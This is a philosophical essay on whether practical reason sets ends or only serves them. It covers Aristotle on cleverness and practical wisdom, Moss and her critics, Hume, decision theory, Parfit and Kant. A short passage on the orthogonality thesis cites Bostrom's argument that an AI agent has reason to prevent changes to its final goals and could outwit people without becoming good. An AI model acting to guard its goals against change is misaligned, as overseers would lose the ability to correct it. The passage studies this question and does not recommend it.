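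The paper gives the example of a woman whose brother and sister-in-law have both been out of work for months. Interest on their loans is mounting and their children are still at school. Her brother is stubborn and proud and will probably refuse help. After several weeks of deliberation, she decides to offer him money. She has not decided what words to use or whether to come straight to the point, and could hardly do so in advance, because much depends on how he reacts. She talks to him briefly at home, sees that it would be better to soften him first, and takes him out to lunch.

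If the sister told someone else in her position to "offer financial help", the advice would be of little use to a person who could not see how to do it. So, contrary to the objection, one cannot always borrow another person's practical wisdom by taking advice. But the paper does not rest its case on this, for two reasons. First, a surgeon also needs skill to carry out a decision to remove an appendix, so the example does not yet distinguish practical wisdom from medicine. Second, the argument so far does not explain why someone who followed the sister's advice and always found the right words by luck would not be acting virtuously.

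To explain this, the paper contrasts golf with speaking a language. A beginner who does everything wrong may still hit a hole-in-one, and it counts as much as an expert's. But someone who perfectly imitates the sounds of a Spanish speaker is not speaking Spanish, because the sounds do not express any knowledge of the language. Medicine is like golf because a treatment can cure the patient even if no one involved understands why it works. Acting virtuously is like speaking a language because it has to express knowledge, specifically knowledge of what makes the action good.

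A clever person could therefore have the right immediate aim and still not be practically wise. A sister might help her brother only because people would talk if she did not. She might make the offer with perfect tact, but she would be attending to what the neighbours could find out rather than to what he needed. The paper borrows a distinction from the Aristotle scholar Sarah Broadie. This sister and a generous one share the "guiding end" of helping the brother, but they have different "defining ends", reputation for the first and generosity for the second.

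On this reading, Aristotle is interested in how people carry out their decisions, which explains why he defines cleverness as a power to do things and succeed, not only to work out what to do. The reading also makes sense of his claim that practical wisdom includes being able to act, and it gives him an answer to the objector that does not depend on chapter 13.

Some of the paper's reading depends on disputed details. It takes Aristotle to be talking about things people do for the sake of a decision, but Anthony Kenny and Hendrik Lorenz have argued that the Greek pronoun could refer to virtue instead. David Charles thinks that an Aristotelian decision has to be fully specific, in which case the sister had not finished deciding when she went to her brother's house. The paper replies that there would still be a gap between deciding and doing, since someone can decide to smile kindly in a particular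 way and fail.

The paper's claim that cleverness belongs only to carrying out decisions is also doubtful. Aristotle says that cleverness and practical wisdom are close as forms of reasoning, which suggests that a clever person is also good at working things out. In W. D. Ross's translation, the bad man who calculates correctly does so "if he is clever", which would confirm this. But other translators omit those words, and the paper prefers a Greek text without them.

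The weak-willed man is also a problem for the view that cleverness is skill in carrying out decisions, since he can be clever and still fail to carry out his own. The paper suggests that he may give up his decisions too easily, or that he may use his cleverness for an aim he has not decided on, such as seducing another man's wife after resolving not to. It does not choose between these explanations or settle whether such failures are failures of thought or of motivation.

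A more serious gap is that the reading does not explain why acting virtuously is valuable. The brother's debts get paid whether his sister is generous or only worried about her reputation. The reading shows that practical wisdom is necessary for acting virtuously, but this makes it useful only to someone who already wants to act virtuously, not just to get the debts paid. Aristotle assumes his readers want this, but the poisoner does not, and his answer to the objector gives her no reason to.

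### What Aristotle concedes

Cleverness is enough for a villain's purposes, and Aristotle does not deny that a villain can have it. Translators disagree about the line in which he seems to say this most directly. In F. H. Peters's version of *Book 6*, we apply the word "clever" to "the prudent man and the villain" alike. In Ross's version, we call "even men of practical wisdom clever or smart", with no mention of the villain. But Aristotle's concession does not depend on this line, because he defines cleverness as the capacity to reach a target, whatever the target is. He also says that practical wisdom cannot exist without cleverness, so the wise person must have the same capacity that makes a villain effective.

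In these chapters, Aristotle sets no limit on how clever a bad person can be. He does say that this "eye of the soul" needs virtue to reach its fully formed state, which might suggest that the capacity changes when a good person has it. On the reading just described, the generous sister also notices things that the merely respectable one does not. But this difference lies in what each is trying to do, and it does not show that the respectable sister is worse at achieving her own aim.

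Cleverness is also a more general capacity than practical wisdom, since Aristotle's definition of it does not mention the good of any creature. He says that what is good is different for human beings and for fish, and that practical wisdom differs accordingly. He reports that people even credit some animals that show foresight about their own lives with practical wisdom.

Aristotle holds that the poisoner is deficient as a reasoner as well as morally, because she lacks practical wisdom, which is an excellence of the part of the soul that reasons. Learning more about drugs, doses and her victim's habits would not give her practical wisdom, and she could already know all of that.

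## Does practical wisdom find the right ends or only what leads to them?

Aristotle thinks a good person needs practical wisdom, but scholars disagree about what it contributes. Their dispute centres on a sentence in Book 6, chapter 12 (1144a7–9), where he says that virtue makes the goal right and practical wisdom makes what leads to it right. "Virtue" here means virtue of character, such as courage or generosity.

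On one reading of Aristotle, reason does not set the goal, and practical wisdom only works out how to reach it. Practical wisdom would then be much like cleverness, which does the same. On the other reading, practical wisdom also helps to find the goal, so reason has some authority over ends, and someone with bad ends may have reasoned badly about them.

The answer depends largely on how we read the Greek phrase that Ross translates as "means". Its literal sense is "the things towards the end", which may be broader. Buying flour is a step towards baking a cake, but deciding what kind of cake to bake may be one too.

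### Goals from character

Jessica Moss (2011), in *Virtue Makes the Goal Right*, takes the sentence at face value and argues that character gives us our ends and the intellect works out how to pursue them. Julius Walter had read it the same way in 1874, but the view later lost nearly all its support.

Her case also rests on other passages, which Sapkota (2016) sets out in *Aristotle on Practical Wisdom and the End of Action* while arguing against her. The clearest is in the *Eudemian Ethics*, Aristotle's other major work on ethics. There he asks whether virtue makes the goal right or the things that lead to it. He answers that it makes the goal right, because one does not reason about the goal but has to lay it down as a starting point. In Book 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* he adds that virtue, whether natural or acquired by habit, teaches correct belief about the starting point, and that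 reason does not.

Moss explains how character could do this by comparing action with science. Scientific proofs start from first principles that no proof can establish, and the intellect grasps these principles directly. In action, character supplies the starting points instead. For example, a child may at first share her food because her parents make her, but with practice she comes to enjoy it, and on Moss's account to enjoy an activity is to perceive it as good. Many such experiences leave her with a general impression of sharing as good. This impression belongs to *phantasia*, the capacity for appearances and mental images, which many animals also have. The intellect then puts the impression into words so she can use it as a premise, but adds nothing to its content.

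Moss calls this view "Practical Empiricism", and it still leaves reason a lot to do. Sapkota notes that Moss counts the question of what would be brave or generous in particular circumstances among the things towards the end.

Moss's reading resembles Hume's view that reason does not set ends, but she wants to keep the two apart. Eikeland (2016), in *If phrónêsis does not develop and define virtue as its own deliberative goal – what does?*, summarises Hume as holding that our passions are simply facts about us. On Moss's reading of Aristotle, however, character gives a person a view of what is good, which can be true or false. A child whose parents taught her to enjoy humiliating others would have a false view.

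Eikeland agrees with Moss that deliberation concerns only what leads to the end, but doubts that she can avoid making reason a mere instrument. If habits supply our ends, he asks, who or what distinguishes good habits from bad ones? Moss could answer that the truth about the human good does, whether or not anyone has reasoned their way to it. That would make some upbringings better than others, but it would not explain how people could find out whether their own had been good.

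### Working out what an end amounts to

David Wiggins, Terence Irwin and John McDowell have defended the idea that deliberation specifies ends as well as finding means to them. Someone who wants to live well can't use a list of means until he has some idea of what living well would be. Russell (2014), in *Phronesis and the Virtues*, accordingly divides decision-making into three parts: having an indeterminate end, making it determinate in the case at hand, and finding effective means to it.

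Suppose that the owner of a bakery wants to be generous to a former employee whose flat has burned down.

1. Her end is to be generous to him. This is too vague for her to look for means, because she does not yet know what she would be trying to bring about.
2. She asks what generosity would be here. She has 5,000 euros in the bank but owes her staff 3,000 of it, and giving that away would be generous only at their expense. A loan would add to the debts he already has. A collection in the shop would raise more than she can give, but he is a private man and would find it humiliating. What he needs most is somewhere to live while he waits for his insurance. She concludes that being generous to him means housing him for three months, quietly and as a gift.
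3. She looks for means. A nearby flat costs 600 euros a month, so three months would cost 1,800, which is within the 2,000 she can spare. She arranges to pay the landlord directly.

Only the third step is about means in the ordinary sense. Paying the landlord causes the man to have a home. Giving him a home is what the baker's being generous consists in, given his situation and hers, rather than a cause of it. If she had chosen the collection, she might have organised it very efficiently and still not have done the generous thing.

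In *Can reason establish the goals of action?*, Bermúdez argues against using such cases to show that reason sets our goals. Aristotle's examples of starting points include healing, wealth and pleasure, which are not especially vague. Aristotle also compares starting points in action to those of geometry, and geometers could not prove theorems from axioms that lacked definite content. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that character provides only an empty wish to live well. But the baker still had a good deal to work out, even though "be generous" also has definite content.

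Moss has a better reply in her later work, which Bermúdez quotes. She argues that specification makes explicit what the original impression already contained, so it "in no way affects what goal we pursue". The baker wanted to be generous at the beginning and still wanted to be generous at the end. A defender of Wiggins could respond that the baker's upbringing may have taught her nothing about insurance, debts or private men. If two people with the same upbringing would reach different conclusions, and only one would be right, it is hard to see how what they both learned already contained the right answer.

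Even if specifying an end changes it, it may not make it better. Suppose the poisoner began with a vaguer desire for revenge. She considered disgracing her enemy, realised that he would not care, and decided that only his death would count. Her deliberation has the same three parts as the baker's, and she may have been just as good at it, but she did not ask whether revenge was worth having.

According to Bermúdez, interpreters such as A. W. Price and Sarah Broadie also give reason the role of testing a goal against the agent's other goals. This test could stop a poisoner who also wanted her victim's children to be happy, but it would not stop one whose other goals all fitted with the murder.

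### Could reason establish the end itself?

Intellectualists, who give reason a part in setting ends, sometimes go further. According to Bermúdez, Irwin holds that a wise man's grasp of the end results from his deliberation, and concludes that Aristotle was wrong to deny that there is reasoning about ethical first principles. McDowell says that Aristotle risks obscuring his own view. These criticisms are hard to accept because Aristotle makes the same point in two treatises, though they could be right, since philosophers sometimes misdescribe their own theories.

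Others avoid this problem by distinguishing deliberation from other uses of the intellect. John Cooper suggests that a virtuous person grasps the ultimate end by intuition and can defend it by dialectic, which is argument from common observations and reputable opinions. Book 1 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, which asks what happiness is, seems to be an argument of this kind. Bermúdez replies that, for Aristotle, only people with good habits can benefit from such arguments, so their grasp of the good cannot have originally come from them. This seems right about the origin, but argument might still correct or extend the grasp of the good that people first get from habit.

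Another proposal appeals to wish, which Aristotle describes as a desire for the good. Grönroos argues that wish is a rational desire that aims by nature at human happiness, even in people who are wrong about what happiness is. Bermúdez accepts that wish may provide its own motivation but denies that it provides a correct picture of the goal. Aristotle says that what appears good to people depends on their character, and that children have wishes from birth, before they can reason.

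### Three tests

In Book 3, chapter 3, Aristotle says that we deliberate about the things towards ends, not about ends. A doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, nor an orator about whether to persuade. This passage is a problem for Irwin but not for the specification reading, since a doctor might still ask what health would amount to for a ninety-year-old patient. Hämäläinen points out in *Aristotle on the Cognition of Value* that the chapter also leaves open how we get our ends, and that the intellect might discern that an end is good without deliberating about it.

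Hämäläinen finds support for this in Book 6, chapter 11, where Aristotle says that particular facts are the starting points for grasping the end, that we must perceive them, and that "this perception is intuitive reason". Moss can accept that we reach a general end from perceived particulars, which is close to her own account of habit. But Aristotle attributes the perception to a form of reason, and she does not.

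The intellectualists' favourite passage is in Book 6, chapter 9 (1142b31–33). In Ross's translation, good deliberation is correctness about what conduces to "the end of which practical wisdom is the true apprehension", which supports their view that practical wisdom grasps the end. But in Greek, "of which" could refer either to the end or to what conduces to it, and on the second reading practical wisdom apprehends only what conduces to the end. Hämäläinen prefers the second reading, although he is defending the role of reason, because he thinks other passages in Book 6 rule out the first.

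Moss can accept either interpretation. According to Bermúdez, she takes the apprehension, on the first interpretation, to be a recognition that one is working towards a given end. The word "true" suggests something more, since a person could recognise that he was working towards a bad end. But a true apprehension of the end need not be reached by reasoning. A woman who learned from her upbringing that generosity is good, and can now say so, apprehends something true. The passage is therefore better evidence that practical wisdom includes knowledge of the end than that it is the source of that knowledge.

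The last test is the function argument in Book 1. Aristotle reasons that a flute player does well by playing well, since playing is what flute players do. Human beings likewise do well by performing their characteristic activity well, and that activity involves reason. Sapkota objects that if a non-rational state sets the right goals, then having the right goals is no part of the human good, which would be odd.

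Moss can answer that Aristotle's function argument includes both the part of the soul that thinks and the part that can obey reason, so well-trained desires could belong to human excellence without doing any thinking. But desires can obey reason only if reason can direct them. Bermúdez thinks this is the main problem for Moss's side, since on her view reason must accept whatever goals character presents. He also thinks that reason cannot directly make anything appear good, and proposes a middle position that he calls "indirect intellectualism". Reason might influence desire indirectly if, for example, a man who realises that he enjoys other people's failures too much makes a practice of congratulating his rivals, in the hope of coming to enjoy their successes.

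### Objections to Moss

Several critics argue that the sentence about virtue and the goal is weaker evidence than it appears. Sapkota points out that Aristotle is answering the objection that a good person has no use for practical wisdom. Aristotle may mean only that even someone who already had virtue, and so the right goal, would still need practical wisdom to pursue it. He goes on to deny that anyone can be fully good without practical wisdom, so the sentence would not show that virtue can set the goal without its help.

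*Reason in Action in Aristotle* has a simpler argument for the same conclusion. A few lines later Aristotle says that virtue makes the choice right, and near the end of chapter 13 he says that the choice will not be right without practical wisdom. So when he says that virtue makes something right, he does not always mean that virtue alone does. These arguments succeed against an appeal to the one sentence, but they are weaker against the passage in the *Eudemian Ethics* where Aristotle says outright that there is no reasoning about the goal.

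Sapkota also uses the weak-willed man as a counterexample. He has the right goal but lacks virtue, so virtue cannot be necessary for having the right goal. The obvious reply is that he grasps the goal incompletely, but Sapkota argues that habit without reasoning cannot provide a complete grasp either. Moss could say that the man lacks a settled enjoyment of the right things, and that habit does provide this. That explanation fits fairly well, since the man's trouble comes from his appetites.

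*Aristotle on the Role of Practical Intellect in Determining the Ends* (Gao, 2021) objects that if good habits were enough for virtue, Aristotle's students would have nothing left to gain from his lectures. He wants them to have good habits before they attend, and says that the lectures are meant to make them good. Moss relies on a remark in Book 2 that habit makes us perfect in the virtues, but in Book 10 Aristotle compares a student with good habits to soil that is ready for seed, and says that such a person's character has only a "kinship to virtue".

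Moss might say that the lectures help by improving practical wisdom, which virtue also requires. Gao replies that Moss cannot say this if practical wisdom deals only with how to pursue ends, because the lectures are about what happiness and the virtues are. Gao suggests instead that people with good habits compare the actions they already recognise as generous, form an account of generosity, and revise both the account and their judgements until they fit. If the lectures can change what a student aims at, Gao's objection damages Moss's view more than the dispute over grammar does.

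In *Aristotle and the Apparent Good* (2012), Moss makes a concession that helps her critics. Aristotle thinks the best life is one of contemplation, which no one can experience by practising brave or generous actions. Moss allows that practical wisdom helps to supply the ultimate end for people who recognise this life as best, though she adds that the intellect reaches it by abstracting from an impression that character provides. If the intellect can add to a person's idea of the good in this case, it is unclear why it never does so with justice or generosity.

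Moss seems right that Aristotle does not think we deliberate about our final ends. The evidence that the intellect contributes nothing to them in any other way is much weaker.

### Cleverness within a good character

On Moss's reading, practical wisdom is roughly cleverness in a person of good character. The weak-willed man is no counterexample, since he is clever but lacks good character. Practical wisdom differs from cleverness in always starting from a true view of the end, but character supplies that view. A poisoner could have the same powers of reasoning and use them for a hateful goal. On the stronger intellectualist readings, reasoning can improve the goal itself.

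Neither side thinks the poisoner is likely to reform. Aristotle says in Book 10 that people who live by passion will not listen to arguments against it, and Bermúdez finds no example in Aristotle's works of a vicious person who reforms through reflection. But the two sides disagree about whether reasoning could ever give her what she lacks.

The disagreement matters more for decent people. Suppose a man grew up enjoying generosity towards his relatives and never thought much about strangers. One day he asks why it was good to help his cousin, decides it was because his cousin was in need, and realises strangers can be in need too. An intellectualist can say that he has improved his end by thinking. Moss could say that his upbringing had already given him the goal of relieving need, and that he has only now seen how far it extends. But if she can say this about every improvement people make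 by thinking, it is unclear what her reading rules out.

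## Hume and the view that reason does not set ends

David Hume argues in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature*, that reason alone never moves anyone to act and can never oppose a passion, by which he means any desire, emotion or instinct, including gentle ones such as kindness to children. If he is right, thinking alone cannot improve the ends of the man who learns to help strangers as well as relatives, even though it seems to. The man either already cared about need or came to care about it, and he used reason only to find where the need was.

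### Hume's argument

1. Reasoning is of two kinds. One works out relations between ideas, as mathematics does, and the other learns about causes and effects from experience.
2. Mathematics alone moves nobody. A merchant adds up his accounts with someone because he wants to know what sum will pay the debt.
3. Knowledge of causes alone moves nobody either. If a person is indifferent to both a cause and its effect, learning that they are connected gives her no motive.
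4. So reason alone never produces an action.
5. Only an impulse in the opposite direction can hold back a passion, and reason has no impulse of its own to supply.
6. So reason cannot oppose a passion.

Hume concludes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

An obvious objection is that people often feel reason and passion in conflict. The man at the dinner who refuses another glass of wine would probably say that his reason had won. Hume replies that a calm passion, such as a settled wish to be well, can govern someone's actions while causing almost no feeling. Reasoning also causes almost no feeling, so people mistake the calm passion for reason. For Hume, strength of mind means that calm passions prevail over violent ones. Unlike Socrates, he thinks that people often knowingly act against their own interest.

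Hume also argues that passions do not represent anything. On his view, a belief is a kind of copy, which may or may not match what it copies, but a man's anger no more refers to another object than his height does. This is hard to accept, since people are usually angry with someone about something. But Hume doesn't need so strong a claim. A farmer's desire for rain is about rain, and a dry week does not make that desire mistaken, though it would make a forecast of rain mistaken.

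Hume does allow two senses in which people can call a passion unreasonable. It may rest on a belief in something that does not exist, or it may lead someone to choose means that will not work. For example, someone may want a fruit because he thinks it is delicious, but he stops wanting it once he is convinced that it is not. Even in these cases, Hume says, only the judgement, not the passion, is strictly unreasonable.

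Suppose the poisoner hates her enemy because she believes he betrayed her brother to the police. If she learned by reasoning that he had not, she might stop hating him and let him live. But if she knows all the facts and still wants him dead, Hume would find no fault with her reasoning. He says it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. He is not recommending this preference, and he can still condemn the poisoner, because he thinks moral disapproval comes from feeling.

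Hume also says it is not contrary to reason for people to prefer what they admit is their own lesser good. This goes further than the view that reason requires people to take the means to their ends. Christine Korsgaard later objected that Hume cannot explain why anyone ought to take those means.

The weakest point in the argument is its first step, that reason discovers only relations of ideas and causes. The rest follows fairly easily from that. But someone who thinks reason can also discover that a thing is worth doing will say this list is incomplete, and Hume does not show in this section that it is complete.

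### From Hume to decision theory

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon held a similar view. In *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983), he called reason "wholly instrumental". Smus, in *Reason in Human Affairs by Herbert Simon*, quotes the passage, which says that reason can help us reach our ends but is little help in choosing them. *Simon and Knight* (Spender, 2024) opens with a similar statement, that reason operates only after it has been given values to achieve and facts about the world.

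Decision theory makes this division of labour exact. In the standard model, which Simon called subjective expected utility, an agent has:

- a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the agent wants it;
- a set of options to choose from;
- consistent probabilities for what will happen;
- a rule, which is to choose the option with the highest expected utility.

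The expected utility of an option *a* is the sum, over its possible outcomes *o*, of each outcome's probability given *a* times its utility: EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*).

Simon called this model "Olympian", fit for a god and not for human minds. People attend to one or a few problems at a time, have to think of the options themselves, and draw conclusions from limited facts. He called this bounded rationality. He also thought emotion useful because it can interrupt a train of thought and direct attention to something more urgent. But these changes concern how well people can pursue their values, which still have to come from somewhere else.

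The model is stricter than Hume in one way, because it requires an agent's preferences to be consistent. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea has no utility function, but the poisoner easily meets the requirement.

### One planner with two utility functions

Suppose a program has to choose one of three drugs for a patient and has estimated the probability of each outcome from the evidence. A physician's version of the program assigns 10 to recovery, 0 to continued illness and −30 to death. A poisoner's version reverses the signs, assigning −10, 0 and 30.

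| Drug | Recovers | Stays ill | Dies | Physician's expected utility | Poisoner's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 7 − 3 = 4 | −7 + 3 = −4 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 5 − 0 = 5 | −5 + 0 = −5 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 − 18 = −17 | −1 + 18 = 17 |

The physician chooses B, because the better chance of recovery with A is not worth the risk of death. The poisoner chooses C. Both use the same probabilities and rule, and differ only in their utilities.

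More evidence could change the physician's choice. If drug A killed only 2 patients in 100 and left 28 ill, its expected utility would rise to 7 − 0.6 = 6.4, and the program should switch to A. Hume allows this kind of correction. But no discovery about the drugs would determine which set of utilities the program should use.

So for at least one kind of possible agent, the same skill can serve opposite ends. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, says that the orthogonality thesis would be trivially true of an AI with a utility function written into its program, because its makers could replace the function with any other. He also points out that many designs, including neural networks, don't work this way, and neither do human beings. An agent that learns its goals might acquire them together with its knowledge of the world, and might have no separate set of utilities to replace.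 We can't tell from the arithmetic which goals such an agent would learn, or whether some goals would tend to accompany great skill.

Armstrong therefore has another argument for the harder cases. If no efficient agent could have a certain goal, then a society determined to build an efficient agent with that goal would have to fail, even with a million years and vast resources. A society that adopted the goal itself would also have to fail to achieve it. He finds both consequences unbelievable, particularly the second.

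Armstrong's argument is strong, though it may not answer one opponent. He allows that the society might build the agent only because a powerful being had threatened to destroy everyone if they failed. Its members would then be planning for a goal they did not share. Someone who thinks that bad ends ruin the reasoning of whoever holds them could accept that decent people can plan well for a bad goal under threat. But this opponent would have to explain why a machine that held the goal as its own could not follow the same reasoning.

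Like Bostrom, Armstrong makes exceptions for goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence or are too complicated for it to use. For agents that people could build, he defends only the weaker claim that high intelligence constrains final goals extremely little. He thinks the thesis is mainly a warning to designers to work carefully on the goals they give an AI.

### Bostrom's defence of the thesis

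One objection to the orthogonality thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover certain truths, perhaps that cruelty is wrong, and that believing them would necessarily change what it wanted. Bostrom replies that if Hume is right that beliefs cannot motivate without a desire, the agent could believe that cruelty is wrong and be unmoved.

Bostrom does not want to depend on Hume, however, and describes three ways in which the thesis could be true even if some beliefs do motivate on their own:

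- The agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override them. The poisoner might feel some reluctance on realising that murder is wrong, and hate her enemy too much to stop.
- The agent might be as intelligent as one likes and never acquire these beliefs.
- The agent might be so unlike us that it had nothing corresponding to beliefs and desires, and still pursue whatever goal its makers gave it.

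He concedes that an agent could be highly intelligent and yet lack something needed for full rationality, which supports the middle possibility. He concedes this because he wants to predict what AI systems would do, and a system that fell short of full rationality could still be very powerful.

Even after this concession, he can hold that an agent could understand people's moral beliefs well enough to predict and outwit them without becoming good. One could object that if moral truths move everyone who understands them, learning this much might make the agent good. But this objection confuses knowing what people think is wrong with knowing that it is wrong. The poisoner has to know that a nurse would be horrified by the plan and call the police. She can know this without being horrified herself, much as an atheist can predict when a religious neighbour will fast.

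### Future Tuesdays

The man who ignores future pain on Tuesdays has what Parfit calls Future Tuesday Indifference. Suppose that on Sunday a dentist offers him an operation on Tuesday without anaesthetic or one on Wednesday with slight discomfort. He chooses Tuesday. He knows that on Tuesday morning he will want to cancel, so he pays a large non-refundable deposit and asks a friend to drive him there. His planning is excellent, even though he is terrible at minimising the pain in his life, because that is not his aim on Sunday. Bostrom can therefore leave open whether the man is irrational.

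Parfit thinks that a man who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays is irrational. In an interview, Parfit (1995) compared this attitude with the common habit of putting off an ordeal even though the delay will make it worse. An ordeal is no less painful, and no less ours, because it is further away or falls on a Tuesday.

Parfit (1984) argues that Hume was wrong to treat reasoning as concerned only with beliefs. There are also reasons for acting, so a desire, though it cannot be false, may be irrational because it gives its owner no reason to act. Parfit imagines someone who simply wants to suffer great pain at some future time, knowing that he will hate the pain and that it will not relieve his guilt or benefit him in any other way. Parfit says that most of us would think this desire irrational.

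Some of Hume's successors say that people have most reason to do what they would want if they knew the facts and were thinking clearly. Parfit replies with the case of a man who has a Doomsday Machine and prefers the world's destruction to a scratched finger. If he would still have this preference when thinking clearly, the theory implies that it would be rational for him to use the machine. A defender might say that nobody who thought clearly could have such a preference. If this is part of what "thinking clearly" means, the defender has already judged some desires irrational in themselves. If it is a prediction about people, it may be false. Parfit adds that even if the prediction is true, a complete theory of rationality should imply that the preference is irrational, not just depend on nobody having it.

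This is a good objection to anyone who wants to keep Hume's theory and avoid its strange consequences, but it is less effective against someone who accepts them. Parfit (2001), in *Rationality and Reasons*, admits that most people now accept theories on which all reasons for acting depend on desires, and says that economists and other social scientists often define rationality in terms of desires. He thinks these theories overlook our reasons for having desires. A Humean can reply that Parfit has shown only that most of us recoil from people who lack certain desires, not that there are any such reasons.

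A Humean can also point out that it is hard to say which ways of caring about time are rational. In *Rationality and Time Bias*, Podgorski (2025) notes that common sense approves of some and not others, but finds the distinction surprisingly hard to justify. For example, most people prefer their suffering to be in the past, even though past pain hurt just as much and was just as much their own.

### Street's reply

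Sharon Street defended the Humean side in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She holds that what people have reason to do depends on what they already value. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes her two interpretations of Parfit's example.

On one interpretation, the man's preferences change at midnight, as in Parfit's own description. On Sunday he makes plans that harm his Tuesday self, and on Tuesday he tries to undo them, almost as if a different person took over his body once a week. Perhaps, then, something seems wrong with him because he works against himself, or because one part of his life mistreats another.

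On the other interpretation, the man is still indifferent to Tuesday's pain when Tuesday comes. Street calls him Indy and supposes that an odd evolutionary history has given him a weekly cycle. Each Tuesday he feels pain but is detached from it, like a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals, so he does not suffer in the ordinary sense. Once we imagine his life in detail, scheduling his operations for Tuesdays no longer seems irrational.

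*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* objects that Indy does not care about Tuesdays as such. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that pain had stopped bothering him. He prefers pain on days when it will not make him suffer, which is an ordinary preference. One could test him by offering a choice between two sessions in a machine that produces experiences. On Tuesday the machine would convince him that it was Wednesday and make him suffer intensely, with no detachment. On Wednesday it would make him suffer moderately. If he picks Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, and if he picks Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit's man.

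This objection shows that Indy is a poor example of the attitude Street wanted to defend, but not that the attitude is a mistake in reasoning. A Humean can say that the man who picks Tuesday is bizarre but has made no error, because he knows exactly what will happen to him. Street's general position commits her to saying much the same of a perfectly consistent Caligula who valued torture, and who on her view would have reason to torture people. Many readers will find this conclusion unacceptable, but in rejecting it they rely on a judgement about what is worth wanting, which is the kind Hume said reason could not make.

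Even if reason can make such judgements, an agent may not act on them. Clarke-Doane (2026) argues in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* that knowing many objective truths about what we ought to do, if there are any, would still not settle what to do. The poisoner might accept that she has conclusive reason to spare her enemy and still regard whether to spare him as an open question.

### Do ends change during inquiry?

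The American philosopher John Dewey made a different objection. He thought that people revise their ends as they find out what achieving them would involve, rather than fixing their ends first and then looking for means. *Ends and Means in Planning* gives an example that may seem to support him, in which a man burned down his house to get rid of the rats in his cellar. The man achieved the end he was thinking about but sacrificed another that he had neglected.

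Hume can easily explain this case. The man wanted to keep his house all along, and reason could have told him that the fire would destroy it. A harder case is a woman who learns the piano to impress her guests and, after two years of practice, comes to love the music and stops caring what the guests think. Music did not turn out to satisfy a desire she already had, and she did not correct a false belief about her guests. Hume would say that practice caused a new passion in her. Dewey could answer that she discovered through practice that music was worth caring about, and that there is no good reason to call only the discovery of means "reasoning". They agree about what happened to her but disagree about whether reason brought about the change. Moss and her critics disagree about Aristotle in a similar way.

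Dewey seems right about how people's ends develop, which makes a planner with a replaceable utility function a poor model of human beings. But other kinds of agent might not revise their ends in the same way. Bostrom argues that an agent usually has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals, because it is less likely to achieve them if it stops wanting them. He allows exceptions, such as an agent that wants to become more compassionate or one that adopts a new goal so that others will trust it. He also observes that we often seem happy to let our values drift, perhaps because we don't know precisely what they are. The piano student would have had little reason to guard her wish to impress people, but a machine that knew it wanted only to count sand would have a reason to avoid any lessons that might make it care about something else.

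## Kant on skill, prudence and morality

Immanuel Kant agreed with Hume that reason often works out how to get something we already want, but he thought reason could also command us to act regardless of what we want. He explains the difference in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (a newer translation of the *Fundamental Principles*) by distinguishing several kinds of "ought".

### Three kinds of imperative

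An imperative, for Kant, tells someone what it would be good to do when that person might not do it. A perfectly good being would need no imperatives, because it would act well anyway. Hypothetical imperatives recommend an action as a means to something else, and a categorical imperative demands it for its own sake. Since Kant divides hypothetical imperatives into two groups, he has three kinds in all:

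- Rules of skill give the means to an end that someone may or may not have. For example, anyone who wants to divide a line exactly in half must draw two arcs from its endpoints.
- Counsels of prudence give the means to happiness, which Kant thinks every human being wants by nature. He mentions advice about diet, thrift, politeness and restraint.
- Commands of morality, such as the command not to make a lying promise, do not depend on any further end.

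Kant uses the physician and the poisoner to illustrate rules of skill (4:415, volume and page of the standard German edition). The physician's instructions for curing a man and the poisoner's for killing him are "to this extent of equal worth", because each achieves its purpose perfectly. Kant is comparing the instructions, not the people, and only as means. He then complains that parents teach their children all sorts of skills, since nobody knows what ends the children will later have, but commonly neglect to teach them to judge which ends are worth having.

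A rule of skill stops applying to someone who gives up the end it serves, while a moral command applies whatever ends a person has. If the poisoner decided to let her enemy live, she could ignore everything she had read about doses.

Counsels of prudence are less certain than rules of skill because nobody can say exactly what happiness consists in. Wealth may bring a man worry and envy. With more knowledge, he may only see more clearly the evils he cannot avoid, and a long life might be miserable. Kant thinks one would have to be omniscient to know what would make one truly happy, so counsels of prudence can only be recommendations of what usually helps.

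### Why Kant renamed the rules of skill

In the *Groundwork*, Kant also called rules of skill "problematic" imperatives, meaning that they assume a merely possible end. He retracted the term in the *First Introduction* that he wrote for his *Critique of the Power of Judgment* but left unpublished. He says there that "problematic imperative" contains a contradiction, and that he should have written "technical imperatives", or imperatives of art.

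Kant prefers to call such rules "technical" because they are theoretical knowledge in the form of instructions. He gives the example of a lever, which balances when the lengths of its arms are in inverse proportion to the forces on them. A 60-kilogram load one metre from the pivot therefore balances a 20-kilogram load three metres away, since 60 × 1 = 20 × 3. Telling a builder to put the smaller load at three metres adds no new knowledge to this. In the same way, the poisoner's instructions only apply facts about what a drug does to the body.

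Bacin (2019), in *The Error in the Groundwork*, finds Kant's correction puzzling, because Kant never explains where the contradiction lies and had already used the word "technical" in 1785. Bacin thinks the change in Kant's account of prudence was more important. In the published introduction to the same *Critique*, Kant classes the rules of both skill and prudence as "technically practical", and in the later *Metaphysics of Morals* he says that all imperatives except the categorical one are technical. *Kant's Revised Account of the Non-Moral Imperatives of Practical Reason* (2018) also argues that the *Groundwork* is unclear about skill and prudence, and that Kant later revised his account. If prudence is a technical skill, Kant is left with a simple contrast between morality and skill.

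### Kant's prudence and Aristotle's

Translators have used "prudence" both for Kant's *Klugheit* and, as Peters does, for Aristotle's practical wisdom. But Kant defines prudence, in the narrowest sense, as skill in choosing the means to one's own greatest well-being.

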